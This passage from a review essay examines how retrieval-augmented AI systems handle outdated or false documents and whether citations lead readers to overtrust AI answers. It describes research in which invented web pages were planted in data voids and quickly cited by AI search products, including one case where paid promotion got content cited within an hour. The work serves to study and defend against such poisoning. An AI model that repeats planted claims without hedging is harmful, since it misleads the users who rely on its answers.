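The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use good evidence, but they had trouble telling which evidence still applied. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in 50 cases by keeping the document and question the same and changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old answer was right before the rule changed and wrong afterwards. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also said when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending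 on the format.

Plenty of old guidance is still valid, so a publication date alone does not show whether a document has been replaced. Search systems can help by including that status in their results when they have it. Ranking newer documents higher is a cruder fix. It lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but it could favour the outdated document when they were wrong.

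### The cost of trusting documents less

Lai and Huang tested an obvious remedy, a prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to give its own knowledge priority. On questions about earlier events that GPT-5.1 could answer without a passage, the share of false answers fell from 33.1% under Baseline to 12.9%. Across five models, the prompt also restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers that Verify had replaced with false ones. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point.

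The test may have missed the main drawback of this improvement. The prompt states that a passage contradicting the model's knowledge is probably wrong, which encourages the model to reject a true correction when it has learned something false or out of date. Lai and Huang grouped questions that a model had answered wrongly with those it had declined, so their results don't show how often this happened.

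In fields that change, what a model learned in training could often be out of date. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 87% of Ahmed and colleagues' questions about recent medical reversals, and GPT-4o answered 76%. A current guideline could correct most of the remaining answers, but only if the model follows the guideline over what it learned in training.

Declining to answer out of caution also loses correct answers. Switching from Baseline to Verify stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from giving 247 false answers, and it declined to answer nearly all of those questions. But it also declined to answer 290 questions that it had previously answered correctly from true passages. The test used equal numbers of true and false passages. If most retrieved pages are true, the same caution would lose many more correct answers for each false one it prevents.

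Pham Van and Tran put this dilemma in mathematical form. They score a system by the percentage of its answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, with refusals counting as zero. If π is the share of documents that are right, a system with a fixed rule for resolving conflicts scores

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents)

A system's average score changes linearly with the share of documents that are right, so a rule that does well when they are all right can do badly when they are all wrong. The GRACE benchmark tests models on the same question when the supplied facts are right, missing, wrong or competing. With one Qwen model, systems that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, a system that starts from the model's own knowledge,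 scored 40 when the facts were right and −8 when they were wrong. Using the middle of those ranges, following the documents scores higher than Astute RAG only if more than about two thirds of the documents are right.

A large disagreement between the model and a retrieved document means that at least one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The existing method AdaCAD gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. On questions that a Llama model could answer unaided, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer for 69.7% of wrong documents, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

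Pham Van and Tran therefore propose setting π separately for each use. Their system first has the model write down relevant facts from parametric knowledge. It does this six times, on the reasoning that a model states what it knows every time and what it guesses only sometimes. Small trained components estimate how reliable each fact is and how likely each candidate answer is to be right. The system then adjusts the odds of any answer that came from the document:

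new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of training documents that were right, 0.25. Suppose the system gives the document's answer a 40% chance of being right, or odds of 2 to 3. Where 90% of documents are right, the adjustment multiplies the odds by 27, and the chance becomes 95%. Where only 10% are right, it divides the odds by 3, and the chance becomes 18%. The system commits to its best candidate only if that candidate's chance of being right is above 50%.

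The other part of the proposal bears more directly on honesty. Before the system chooses, the model writes an answer that labels which claims come from the document and which come from its training. In the cell phone example, it might label 1983 as coming from the page and 1973 as coming from training. Readers would then know that they can check 1983 by opening the page and that 1973 has no retrieved source. An ordinary cited answer blurs this distinction whenever the model adds something from training. Pham Van and Tran scored the answers automatically, so they did not test whether the labels help readers.

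When given wrong contexts for questions it could answer unaided, the Qwen model answered correctly only 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With written notes of what the model knew, this rose to 67.0%. Across all of GRACE, the full system scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative.

Those results come from the data that Pham Van and Tran used for development. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained changes, the Llama version of the method scored −29.1. It beat several rival methods but did worse than one that ignored the document and declined most questions, which scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, which the Qwen model usually got wrong without documents, the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. The method helps when the model knows the answer and the documents are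 unreliable, but it can do harm when the model knows little.

Someone also has to supply π. A hospital could estimate it by checking a sample of its own documents. Estimating it for a web search engine is harder because the share of reliable pages varies by subject, and some subjects may have no reliable pages.

### False pages on the open web

Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a *data void*. A model is unlikely to have learned about such a subject in training, and a search may find no second page that contradicts the first. In that case, the remedies above can't help, because the model has nothing to check the first page against.

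For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created 56 data voids, published one page of invented claims for each, and later asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The relevant page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Usually the answer cited it, but a few answers used its content without a link or listed the link without using the content. The 15 pages least visible to search engines never appeared, while the other 41 appeared in 42.3% of the answers to questions about their data voids.

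Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page's content, 26.8% contained a warning or a hedge, such as a note that no official source confirmed the claim. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, repeated invented claims without either.

The user's tone affected how often answers included warnings more than how often they included the page. Among answers that cited or used a page, 41% included a warning when the user sounded sceptical and 16% when the question was neutral. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Guerra and colleagues also found no significant difference between the three products. People can't readily protect themselves by switching chatbots or sounding doubtful.

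AI search platforms can pick up new material quickly. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted articles containing traceable invented phrases and then queried ten Chinese and English platforms every day. Eight of the ten cited the articles about an invented concept within seven days. Only three cited the articles about a widely discussed opinion question, and only three cited those about an invented product.

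Over the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated one of the invented phrases, so answers often cited an article without repeating its distinctive claims. The lower rate for the opinion question suggests that existing coverage offers some protection, but the topics also differed in other ways. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, at least one platform picked up nine of them, and 32.4% of answers included a citation.

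AI platforms can keep citing a false page after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles from the first experiment after eleven days, and some platforms continued to cite them during the remaining four days of the test. The team also paid a marketing company to promote an invented research topic. One platform cited a resulting post and repeated its invented terms within an hour. This single purchase shows that companies already sell such services, but not how often they work.

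Both studies used invented subjects so the researchers could trace the results and avoid harming anyone. A false page about a real subject, such as vaccines, would have to compete with many good ones. Guerra and colleagues also assumed that the user had already come across the unusual term or framing and included it in the question. The 31% figure therefore applies to people already asking about a data void, not to web searches in general.

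Measuring how often AI search relies on bad pages in ordinary use is much harder. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. AI-written pages can be accurate and detection tools make mistakes, so this figure isn't an error rate, but some of the evidence behind these answers may contain another model's hallucinations. The average credibility of the cited websites doesn't rule this out, since many popular sites let anyone post. On average, 12.7 of the 20 sites cited most by each platform in Liu and colleagues' study accepted posts from ordinary users.

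### What an ordinary search would have shown

In a data void, an ordinary search engine would probably return the same false page, perhaps as the first result. But Guerra and colleagues argue that the reader would at least see the context. A page of results from obscure blogs and forums, with no established news outlet or official body, is a sign that the subject has little reliable coverage. An AI answer replaces that list with a few confidently worded paragraphs. Even when coverage is plentiful, the reader sees little of it, because chatbots such as ChatGPT cite few of the pages they retrieve.

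Readers do not always notice these signs in ordinary search. Guerra and colleagues describe earlier cases in which search results led people to extremist material, which they tended to trust more because they had found it themselves. Neither Guerra nor Liu and their colleagues compared readers of AI answers with readers of ordinary results, so the size of any difference is unknown.

An answer that cites the only page available can look the same as one that cites the best of forty. The search system has the information to distinguish them, and it could report that it found only one source without judging whether that source is true. Liu and colleagues suggest also marking citations that are unusually recent or come mainly from sites where anyone can post, but they have not tested whether such labels work.

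## Do citations make readers trust answers more than they should?

Citations slightly raise the trust people report in AI answers, and participants in one large experiment did not report less trust when one of the links was bad. So readers don't reliably trust badly sourced answers less. But most experiments on citations don't show whether readers trust answers more than the evidence warrants, because they did not compare right answers with wrong ones.

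The studies also measured different outcomes. Some asked people how much they trusted an answer. Others measured belief, such as whether people thought a claim was true or how much they agreed with a policy. A few recorded behaviour, such as opening a link or editing a draft. Often one of these outcomes changed while the others did not.

### Valid links, bad links and no links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 people to resemble the US adult population, though only 9% were 65 or over, compared with 22% of US adults. In spring 2024, each participant read answers to nine search queries, such as "how often do adults need vaccines" and whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Everyone read the same text from Google's AI search, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one way of presenting it, for example with links, with colored highlights,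 or in the style of an ordinary Google result that no AI had written.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five to get a trust score. They also asked how willing participants were to share the answer with a friend.

| Presentation | Compared with | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
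|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer with links | AI answer without links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One link is bad | All links are valid | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Same text shown as ordinary search | AI answer without links | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Highlights showing how certain each claim is | AI answer without links | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only uncertain claims highlighted | Certain and uncertain claims highlighted | −0.338 | −0.490 |
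| "Few users found this helpful" | "Most users found this helpful" | −0.213 | −0.286 |

Adding links had a small effect, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Telling people that few, rather than most, other users had found such answers helpful made more than twice as much difference. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology.

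Li and Aral made a bad link by replacing one of an answer's links with a broken one (for five queries) or with a working link to an irrelevant page (for two). Any other links stayed valid, so participants could easily miss the bad one. The result makes it unlikely that one bad link cancels the trust gained from having links, but it doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad. The study also didn't test the most common failure in current products, a working link to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Readers would probably find that even harder to notice.

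Two of the nine answers happened to be wrong. Google's AI answered a question about how government policy can fight inflation by suggesting more spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and it cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though anyone who opened the article could have found the mistake. This is a small piece of direct evidence for overtrust. Links had no significant effect on trust in the other wrong answer, which misreported the ages in a vaccine recommendation.

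Li and Aral also conclude that people trust identical text less when they think an AI wrote it. The evidence for this is weaker. The 0.043 difference in trust passed a conventional significance test but failed a second one, in which the researchers reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance would produce a gap that large (p = 0.27). The difference in willingness to share passed both tests. If the trust estimates are right, adding links raises trust by more than the AI label lowers it.

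The paper's conclusion about highlighting needs a similar correction. Green marked claims for which a Google search found similar content, and orange marked claims for which it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The abstract says that highlighting confidence makes people less trusting "whether that confidence is high or low", but participants saw either both colors or only orange, never green alone. If they saw the two versions about equally often, the figures in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33, while both colors left it almost unchanged. Orange warnings therefore lowered trust, as a warning about a disputed claim should, but the experiment gives no reason to think that signs of high confidence did.

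### Random citations and the people who check them

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 303 participants each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. The researchers then ran a web search on the answer and attached zero, one or five of the results as citations. For some participants, they replaced these with links taken at random from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

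Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation made a significant difference, but having five instead of one did not. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated

change in trust = 0.394 (if the answer has citations) − 0.268 (if the citations are random)

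Random citations raised trust by about 0.13 compared with none, a third of the gain from relevant ones. A difference this small could easily be chance, although Ding and colleagues say that even random citations increased trust. They treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

The lower trust in answers with random citations is hard to explain too. Participants could see that a citation was random only by hovering over it, and they did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. If those answers accounted for the whole 0.268-point difference in trust, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with relevant citations would have needed an average above 10, the top of the scale. People who discovered a random citation might have trusted later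 answers less, but Ding and colleagues found no such effect. Much of the difference in trust may reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. This doesn't show that checking makes people more critical, because people also choose what to check. Someone who already knows that the first cell phone call took place in 1973 has no reason to look at the source and will give the answer a high rating. If the next answer surprises them, they may check it because they doubt it, and might have rated it low even without a link. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern because they based the study on a theory that treats trust as the opposite of monitoring, so that people check what they don't trust.

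To separate the two explanations, a study would need to ask a random half of participants to open the links. Hovering over a citation number is also a poor measure of checking, since it can happen by accident. In the five-citation group, 59 of 101 people hovered over a number at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the one-citation group, perhaps partly because there were more numbers on the page.

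### How often people open the links

The best browsing data comes from the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 distinct Google searches in March 2025.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
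|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the Overview | 1% | n/a |
| Opened a link from the search results | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The last two differences remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But people weren't randomly assigned to see an Overview, so the data can't prove that seeing one made them click less.

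The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each Overview, and they repeated the searches in April to collect the pages, so some people may have seen different sources in March. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google criticized the study's "flawed methodology" and called the searches unrepresentative. But even if the true rate were five times as high, people would open a cited source on only one visit in twenty. The data is also more than a year old, and Google has since redesigned the product.

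People say they are more careful than this. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. Both findings could be true if people check only the few answers that matter to them, or if they check chatbots more than search summaries. Not opening a link is also reasonable when the question is trivial or the reader already knows the answer.

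Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who valued sources but complained about the effort of checking them. One thought a high-confidence label meant the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Readers could easily assume the same about an answer with citations.

People seldom open a chatbot's sources, even when their task calls for it. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 participants questioned a chatbot about a controversial topic and then wrote a short essay. They were asked to find credible and accurate information and to send at least four messages. On average, they opened only 0.32 to 0.85 sources per session, depending on how the chatbot displayed them.

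In Li and Aral's experiment, people spent 5.9 seconds longer on an answer when it had links. That is too short to read a source, but it is an average, so a few people could have read sources carefully while many opened none.

### Can the position of the sources change opinions?

He and Liu mainly set out to compare ways of displaying sources. One group saw no sources. The others could view them in a list that opened on request, a pop-up that appeared when the mouse passed over a citation, a list below the answer, or a sidebar that lined up each source with the sentence citing it. The topics were universal health care, gene editing in human embryos and the regulation of social media.

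The sidebar and the lists below the answer attracted far more attention, with about 24 to 27 mouse movements over sources per person, compared with 4 to 5 for the other two designs. Participants opened the fewest sources when a pop-up showed the title and a short extract, perhaps because they treated these as enough.

The design had little effect on ratings such as credibility and satisfaction. But people who saw the sidebar shifted further towards agreeing with the proposal they had discussed than people who saw no sources (β = 1.89, p < 0.05). None of the other three designs had a significant effect on agreement. He and Liu suggest that keeping sources visible beside the text may make an answer more persuasive.

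If so, sources can change opinions without changing how credible people say an answer is, and a trust survey would miss the effect. But the finding is fragile. He and Liu tested four designs against nine outcomes, so at the usual threshold about two of the 36 comparisons would look significant by chance. Their model also lets the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations, so the figure of 1.89 strictly applies to a conversation with no citations. The estimated effect shrinks by 0.06 with each citation and would reach zero at about 31 citations, although this trend was not significant. The model also controls for mouse movements and clicks, which the design affected.

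These policy questions have no agreed right answer, so greater agreement isn't necessarily an error. The experiment measured persuasion, not overtrust.

### Well-sourced answers against clear ones

Retrieval usually changes an answer's content as well as adding links, and readers may care more about the content. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers and said which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The other covered only one aspect of the question or relied on what the model had learned in training.

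Without any information about sources, participants trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. Some of the rest were ties, because the scale let people trust both equally. In their comments, participants often said they preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered more practical advice.

The researchers then showed the same pairs with a truthful explanation of each answer's strengths and weaknesses, such as a list of supporting passages or a note about missing topics. Participants now favoured the better answer in 165 comparisons. This is a large improvement, but the explanations made the choice easy. Answers from parametric knowledge, for example, came with a note that they had no traceable origin. Participants still did not favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of taste,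 such as which Marvel film is best.

"Better" here meant better sourced or more complete, not more accurate. An answer from parametric knowledge can be correct, so a participant who preferred one was not necessarily wrong. Six people also supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the results depend heavily on their preferences. The comments are still consistent with the Search Arena votes and the persuasion experiments, in which people responded to detail they had not checked.

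### When people have to judge whether an answer is right

To test for overtrust, researchers need to know which answers are right and which are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind. Participants answered factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. They recorded whether participants relied on Theta's answer, whether participants' final answers were right, how confident they felt and whether they opened a source.

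As optimists predict, sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on incorrect ones. This result reflects what people decided, not just how they felt. Explanations without sources tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources also made participants more confident in their own answers, and some participants still relied on wrong answers.

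Warren and colleagues, summarising the experiment, add that people who verified the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI. As in Ding and colleagues' study, people chose whether to check, and careful people may both open more links and make better judgements. But Kim and colleagues varied at random whether sources were available, so this problem doesn't affect their finding that sources helped overall.

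*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar benefit in data analysis. A chatbot's citations linked each claim about a dataset to the steps and results of the analysis behind it. People rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. Showing the computer code instead did less to expose the incorrect claims. A citation that displays the relevant result is probably easier to check than a link to a long web page.

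Warren and colleagues' own experiment is less encouraging. They showed 5,151 people a right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with one of several indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. The indicators had small effects on first impressions, including trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. That is reassuring only when people eventually learn whether an answer was right, and someone who reads an AI Overview and closes the page may never find out.

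### Interfaces that break answers into claims

Designers have tried to make checking easier by dividing an answer into separate claims. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in an answer to claims and evidence in a set of research papers. The tool shows which of the answer's claims have no support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. The researchers compared it with an ordinary citation interface, in which clicking a highlighted sentence brings up the source text.

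Twenty-six NASA researchers used both interfaces to revise AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. After each task, they rated their trust in the language model from 1 to 7. The team also measured how much of the draft they kept:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model | 4.22 | 3.68 |
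| Reliance on the draft | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the final text | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but reliance and confidence did not change significantly. People still left about three quarters of the model's text unchanged. Many blamed the slow system and the limit of about 20 minutes per task for this. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Time pressure is also common outside experiments, so the result may be realistic.

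The measure of reliance doesn't show whether participants were right to keep the text. Someone who checked every claim, found no errors and changed nothing would score 1, and so would someone who changed nothing without checking. Lower trust isn't necessarily better. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

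*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps people decide what to check. It lists the most doubtful details in a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen participants, mostly university students, used the tool on one answer. On another, they used a simpler interface that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They had to make exactly five checks on each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

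With U-Lens, participants used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct details, compared with 1.75 with the simpler labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. But the share of checked details that they judged correctly rose only from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. Almost every detail they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so a participant who marked them all as wrong would have scored about 97%. Participants therefore had trouble judging whether a suspicious claim was true, even once they had found it.

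Guiding people's attention also has a drawback. Six participants worried that following the list broke up their reading, and one admitted, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". If a tool like this misses an error, its users may be more likely to miss it too. Participants had to make five checks, so we can't tell from this experiment how many they would have made by choice.

### What would have to be measured to settle the question

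The next table shows what each study measured, and whether it compared people's responses to right and wrong answers or claims.

| Study | Trust | Belief | Behaviour | Compared right and wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Five-item rating | Not measured | Time and clicks | No, although two answers contained errors |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 10 | Not measured | Mouse over citations | No |
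| Chapekis and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Links opened | No |
| He and Liu | Credibility rating | Agreement with a proposal | Mouse over sources, links opened | No |
| Łajewska and Balog | Which answer people trusted more | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Confidence in own answer | Final answer to the question | Reliance, links opened | Yes |
| *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims* | Not measured | Perceived accuracy | Not measured | Yes |
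| Warren and colleagues | Rating | Perceived accuracy | Checking habits, as reported in the survey | Yes |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Rating | Not measured | Edits to a draft | No |
| Mei and colleagues | Not measured | Whether checked details were correct | Choice of checks, time | Yes |

The formula for false beliefs depends on the share of wrong answers that readers accept, and Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring that share. Its good result is compatible with the less encouraging findings about trust, because citations can have opposite effects on people who open them and people who don't.

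Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong answers when there are no citations. With citations, those who open them accept only 10%, while those who don't are slightly reassured and accept 42%. If c is the share of readers who open them, then

share of wrong answers accepted = 10% × c + 42% × (1 − c)

If 30% of readers open the citations, as might happen in an experiment that asks people to find the right answer, acceptance falls to 32.4%. If 1% do, it rises to 41.7%. At 6.25%, the citations have no net effect on acceptance. All of these numbers except the 1% are invented, and the true effect on people who don't check could be larger, smaller or zero. But the example shows how the same citations could help participants in a laboratory and slightly mislead people using a search engine.

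To find out, researchers could take real answers from current products, including wrong ones, show them with and without their links, and record what people conclude and which links they open. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses part of this design, but it compares kinds of explanation instead of citations. Half of the AI's eight answers are wrong, and participants earn 25 cents for each one they judge correctly. People rarely have that incentive to check answers when they search, so a trial would also need an unpaid group. Search companies could run the experiment on their ordinary users, but Li and Aral think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.
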